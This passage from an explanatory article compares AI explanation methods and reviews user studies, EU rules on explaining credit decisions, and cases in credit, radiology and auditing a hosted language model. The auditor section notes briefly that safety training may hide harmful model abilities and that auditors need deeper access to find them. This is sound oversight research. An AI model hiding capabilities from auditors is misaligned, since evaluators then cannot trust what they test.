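Finally, the choice depends on computing time and on the harm an explanation could do. The harm from a misleading explanation can range from an afternoon wasted by an engineer studying a heat map to a year lost by an applicant following bad advice. Released explanations can also leak information about the training data. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) found this for both LIME and counterfactuals in *XposedMIA*.

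| Method | Required access | Usable models | Typical model passes | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs, preferably scores | Any | Often thousands | A weight for each word, column or image patch | Weights depend on the kernel width and on what replaces removed parts |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs, preferably scores | Any | Hundreds to thousands | Contributions that add up to the score | Opposite effects of the same part can cancel |
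| Paired inputs | Outputs | Any | Two per pair, more if answers vary | The effect of changing one concept | The edit changes something else as well |
| Random or genetic counterfactual search | Outputs | Any, best with few features | Hundreds to thousands | An altered input | Unnecessary or unrealistic changes |
| Gradient-based counterfactual search | Gradients | Differentiable models | One forward and one backward per step, often for hundreds of steps | An altered input | Stops too early, or returns an adversarial example on images |
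| Exact counterfactual search | Complete internals | Tree ensembles and small networks | A solver run, often of seconds or minutes | The nearest counterfactual, with a proof | Too slow for large models |
| Image counterfactuals from a generator | Outputs or gradients | Image classifiers | A few to dozens, plus many passes through the generator | A realistic altered image | Shows what the generator learned instead of what the classifier uses |
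| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | Convolutional networks, and transformers after adaptation | One forward and one partial backward | A coarse heat map | Can highlight regions that the network ignores or counts against the class |
| Activation patching | Control over activations | Neural networks | Two, plus one for each component tested | The effect of each component | Depends on the contrasting input |

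### User studies with heat maps and counterfactuals

The clearest result in favour of counterfactuals comes from Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a generator to turn each X-ray into a similar one that the network would classify the other way. Each of their 118 participants saw either the counterfactuals, LIME's five most important superpixels, or heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's score back through its layers. Only eight participants had experience in health care. The participants then predicted the network's answers for 12 X-rays, half of which it had classified wrongly.

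Participants with counterfactuals did much better, by 1.55 standard deviations compared with LIME and 1.47 compared with LRP. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large. But the task may have favoured counterfactuals, because they give a hint about the network's prediction that heat maps don't. A counterfactual is meant to show the opposite class, so if the lungs become clearer as the participant moves the slider, the network probably predicted "pneumonia".

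The participants' written accounts of what the network looks for are better evidence of understanding. Those who had seen counterfactuals mentioned cloudiness in the lungs, the correct answer, more often than the LIME group did, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The LIME group understood the network less well but trusted it about as much. Mertes and colleagues expect counterfactuals to help most when texture matters more than location, as it does with cloudy lungs. The study had no Grad-CAM group and no group without explanations.

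Counterfactuals look less impressive next to a simpler alternative. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 2022) trained a network on computer-drawn animals and asked people which of five features it used. The network could run in reverse, so it could produce counterfactuals without a separate generator. The 62 participants who saw these counterfactuals were right 84.5% of the time. Another 71 saw only a grid of images sorted by the network's score and were right 80.8% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and the grid needs only black-box access.

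The averages combine features on which counterfactuals had opposite effects. Counterfactuals helped people notice that the network used the animal's colour (82.3% against 59.2%). But they made people more likely to think, wrongly, that the background mattered, and accuracy on that question fell from 95.8% to 79.0%. The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the network used it.

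The evidence for heat maps is also mixed. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, reports benefits when people look for bias in a model, but finds no convincing evidence that heat maps help people classify simple images. In one reviewed study, heat maps helped or harmed depending on whether the AI was right.

For tabular data, a single counterfactual may be no more helpful than no explanation. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model's prediction. Participants received no explanation, feature importance scores, one counterfactual, or an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature. Only the interval group made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. It was also the only group that chose the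 model's prediction over its own judgment significantly more often, but this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

Interval explanations did better than no explanation, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so Röber and colleagues go too far in calling interval explanations clearly superior. No group became significantly better at predicting the model's output for a new house.

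LIME has done well in at least one study of this type. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), crowd workers did a task that required counterfactual reasoning about a model. Those given LIME averaged 69.4% accuracy, though results varied widely between people. Workers given SHAP or no explanation did no better than guessing. This fits the impossibility theorem in the previous section, which covers SHAP but not LIME.

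*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) is the most direct challenge to counterfactuals as advice. Participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been turned down for an internship, and chose courses for them to take before reapplying. The rejection letter contained either a counterfactual or "reason codes", a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most. Participants also had a course timetable, which was not available to the model.

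In the main experiment, with 100 participants, success rates were almost the same, at 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, but the length of successful plans depended on the timetable. When the recommended courses took three semesters to complete, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes, because most people followed the counterfactual even though a faster plan existed. When the timetable suited the recommendation, counterfactuals led to slightly faster plans (2.00 semesters against 2.08). Since 74% of participants preferred counterfactuals, choosing a method by preference would have led to slower plans in the three-semester cases.

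Two follow-up experiments tested other forms of explanation. Adding how important each skill was to the list made no significant difference. Showing two counterfactuals led to more successful applications than reason codes did, but the plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the advice. The participants planned for fictional students, and people planning their own lives might question a recommendation more readily.

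Other studies do find benefits from counterfactuals. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), novices learned by trial and error how to feed imaginary animals, and those who received counterfactuals performed better than those who received no explanation. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023), a test with 207 people found that using the same target value for several similar cases, such as "50 hours a week" for everyone, modestly improved their understanding of a model. In *Show Me How* (2025), a study with 34 participants, a conversational agent helped turn counterfactuals about heart disease risk into practical advice, though people who had used such agents before benefited more.

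These results are hard to combine because researchers rarely test one method against another. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that only 21% had been tested with users and only 7% had been compared with another method. It is much easier for an explanation to beat no explanation at all, as in the study of imaginary animals, than to beat a short list of reasons or a sorted grid of examples.

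### A refused loan applicant and a hosted model

Suppose a lender rents a credit model from another company, sends it 20 facts about each applicant, and gets back a score. A refused applicant wants to know what would lead to approval. The lender has black-box access and the applicant has none, so applicants depend on what the lender and the model's owner are willing or obliged to tell them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a minimum for explanations by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

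The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's personal data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

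That remark comes close to describing a counterfactual, but only as an explanation that the Austrian court might accept. It doesn't require the nearest counterfactual, or one that the person could act on. A letter containing only "a debt of £5,000 would have been enough" may also fall short of the general rule, because it leaves out the other data that the model used. The words "actually applied" are also a reason to be careful with surrogates, whose weights can misdescribe the model.

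The ruling also requires a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Wachter and colleagues had recommended counterfactuals partly to avoid this conflict, but a company can't assume that a counterfactual will satisfy every request. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court had already held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the company that computes the score may also owe an explanation.

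Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method, and a list of the main factors fits its wording at least as well as a counterfactual does.

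Under the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that classifies and regulates high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so the proposal didn't change its date. But the right in Article 86 depends on the classification, so a postponement would make it unclear whether anyone could use the right in the meantime. A lender should check the Act's consolidated text, and its duties under the GDPR apply regardless of the delay.

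Lenders in the United States have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and Hamdache and colleagues cite this duty as one motive for offering explanations. Lists like the reason codes in the internship study are already common in credit scoring.

For this applicant, the lender should run a genetic algorithm or another search that needs only the model's outputs, hold the unchangeable features fixed, and check the results on the live model. It should also offer several counterfactuals. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers' preferred counterfactuals matched the ones chosen by distance in only 63.81% of cases. The sample was very small, but the result supports letting applicants say which changes would be hard for them.

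The counterfactuals should come with a short list of the main reasons for the decision, which the applicant can use if none of the suggested changes is practical. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites evidence that people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than feature importance, but that a counterfactual unsuited to the person may be worse than a list of features.

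Even a suitable counterfactual doesn't show how to make the change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore recommend looking for the set of actions that requires the least effort, accounting for each action's effects, instead of the nearest altered input. Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job to reach an income of £40,000. This resets the number of years with the current employer, and if the model also uses that number, the applicant may still be rejected. Calculating such effects requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which neither black-box nor white-box access to the credit model provides.

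### A radiology team with its own classifier

A hospital that trained its own X-ray classifier has white-box access, so it can use any method in the table that suits a neural network. If the network is a DenseNet, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is a quick and sensible way to see which parts of the image supported a finding.

Many hospitals would also want the heat map to warn the radiologist when the network is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with a DenseNet and a vision transformer. They trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated them there, at Stanford Hospital, and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with more than 300,000 decisions per network.

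Grad-CAM heat maps often missed the abnormality. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the correct region 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the map's total weight inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A sensible-looking map has a high ratio. If such maps accompany correct decisions, the ratio should help separate right answers from wrong ones.

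The concentration of the heat maps barely helped to identify errors. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence, measured by how far the score was above the threshold, reduced this to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it only to 50.3%, and at the training hospital this slightly raised the error rate. The researchers also built an error detector from two measures of confidence and tuned it at the training hospital. Adding the heat maps didn't meaningfully improve the detector at any site, and made it worse for the DenseNet in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps went with fewer errors there but with slightly more at the training hospital.

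For the DenseNet, LIME and SHAP maps also carried some information about errors in Hanoi but not at the training hospital. For the transformer, they were close to chance at every site. Chapagai and colleagues give a reason to expect little from Grad-CAM on a network like this DenseNet. The Grad-CAM map is an exact rearrangement of the class score, so it can't be independent evidence about whether that score is right.

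The study measured only how much the maps concentrated on the chest, and no radiologist used them to make a decision. A person might still notice that a map highlights a hospital tag, which this measure would treat like any other region outside the chest. Heat maps are therefore more useful to the team developing the classifier than to a doctor deciding about one patient.

At a new hospital, the team should first reset the thresholds. With the old threshold, the DenseNet's sensitivity to edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, although the model still generally ranked patients with edema above those without it. A few hundred locally labelled X-rays might fix this problem, which no explanation method does.

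Counterfactual images are worth adding if the team suspects that the network relies on something other than disease, or wants to show how cloudy a lung has to be before the classification changes. The team has the images and gradients it needs to train a generator. Large changes to the images helped lay people in the GANterfactual study but may annoy radiologists. Mertes and colleagues warn that experts could find such changes exaggerated, and suggest generating images closer to the decision boundary. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a method that replaces the trained generator with a database of explanations from positively classified training images.

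### An outside auditor of a hosted language model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model, available only through an interface, recommends male and female job applicants at different rates. The auditor can't use Grad-CAM or activation patching, because both need access to the model's internals, but can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and pronouns and compare the answers. If the requirement is that gender must not matter when qualifications are equal, this comparison directly measures the relevant effect.

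The number of calls the auditor needs depends on what the interface returns. If it gives the probability of "interview" and "reject", one call for each version is enough. If it returns only text and the answers vary, the auditor has to repeat each call and count the answers. If the model recommends an interview about half the time, 1,000 calls for each version still leave a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points on the difference. Spreading the calls over many applications is better than repeating one pair, because it also shows whether the effect is general.

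LIME could show which words in one application mattered, but the auditor is asking about a concept, which may be spread over many words. An uncooperative model owner can make both attributions and counterfactuals misleading.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. Black-box tests show how a system behaved only on the inputs someone thought to try, which is a weak basis for conclusions about other inputs. They also make it hard to examine parts of a system separately or to find out why it failed. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, look for knowledge that doesn't normally show in the model's outputs, and fine-tune the model to see whether its safety training is hiding harmful abilities. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to documentation,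 training data, code and the developer's own test results.

The argument for using a model's weights is strongest for finding rare or hidden failures. It is weaker for explaining ordinary decisions, because some black-box methods did well in both the LIBERTy benchmark and the recourse benchmarks. Access to the weights would help a lot if an auditor has to certify that no unusual phrasing triggers discrimination, but it adds little if the auditor only wants to compare interview rates.

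Developers have reasons to refuse auditors this access. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so a leak could give competitors the product or let others remove its safeguards. Training data and methods may be trade secrets, and an auditor's findings may create legal trouble. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer can keep the weights and let auditors run their own analyses on its servers without seeing or copying the parameters, or invite them to work in a secure room on its premises, with confidentiality agreements like those that financial auditors sign.

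An interface can offer partial access between the two extremes by returning probabilities, accepting fine-tuning data, or reporting selected activations. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposes a dedicated research interface with features like these. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already lets scientists intervene remotely on the internals of large models. The models it hosts have public weights, so it demonstrates the technique but doesn't test whether a company would allow it on a secret model.

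Secure hardware could run an auditor's private test on a company's private model without revealing either to the other party. OpenMined, a non-profit, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, using a small public model as a stand-in. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to GPT-5's reasoning traces (the text it writes before its final answer) and answered some questions about the model's development. The traces are more than an ordinary customer gets, but they don't let an evaluator compute gradients or intervene in the model's computation.

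Regulators may be able to get more access to a model than private auditors. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. For the hiring audit, the most useful first request would be much smaller: answer probabilities, a version of the model that won't change during the tests, and permission to send enough queries.
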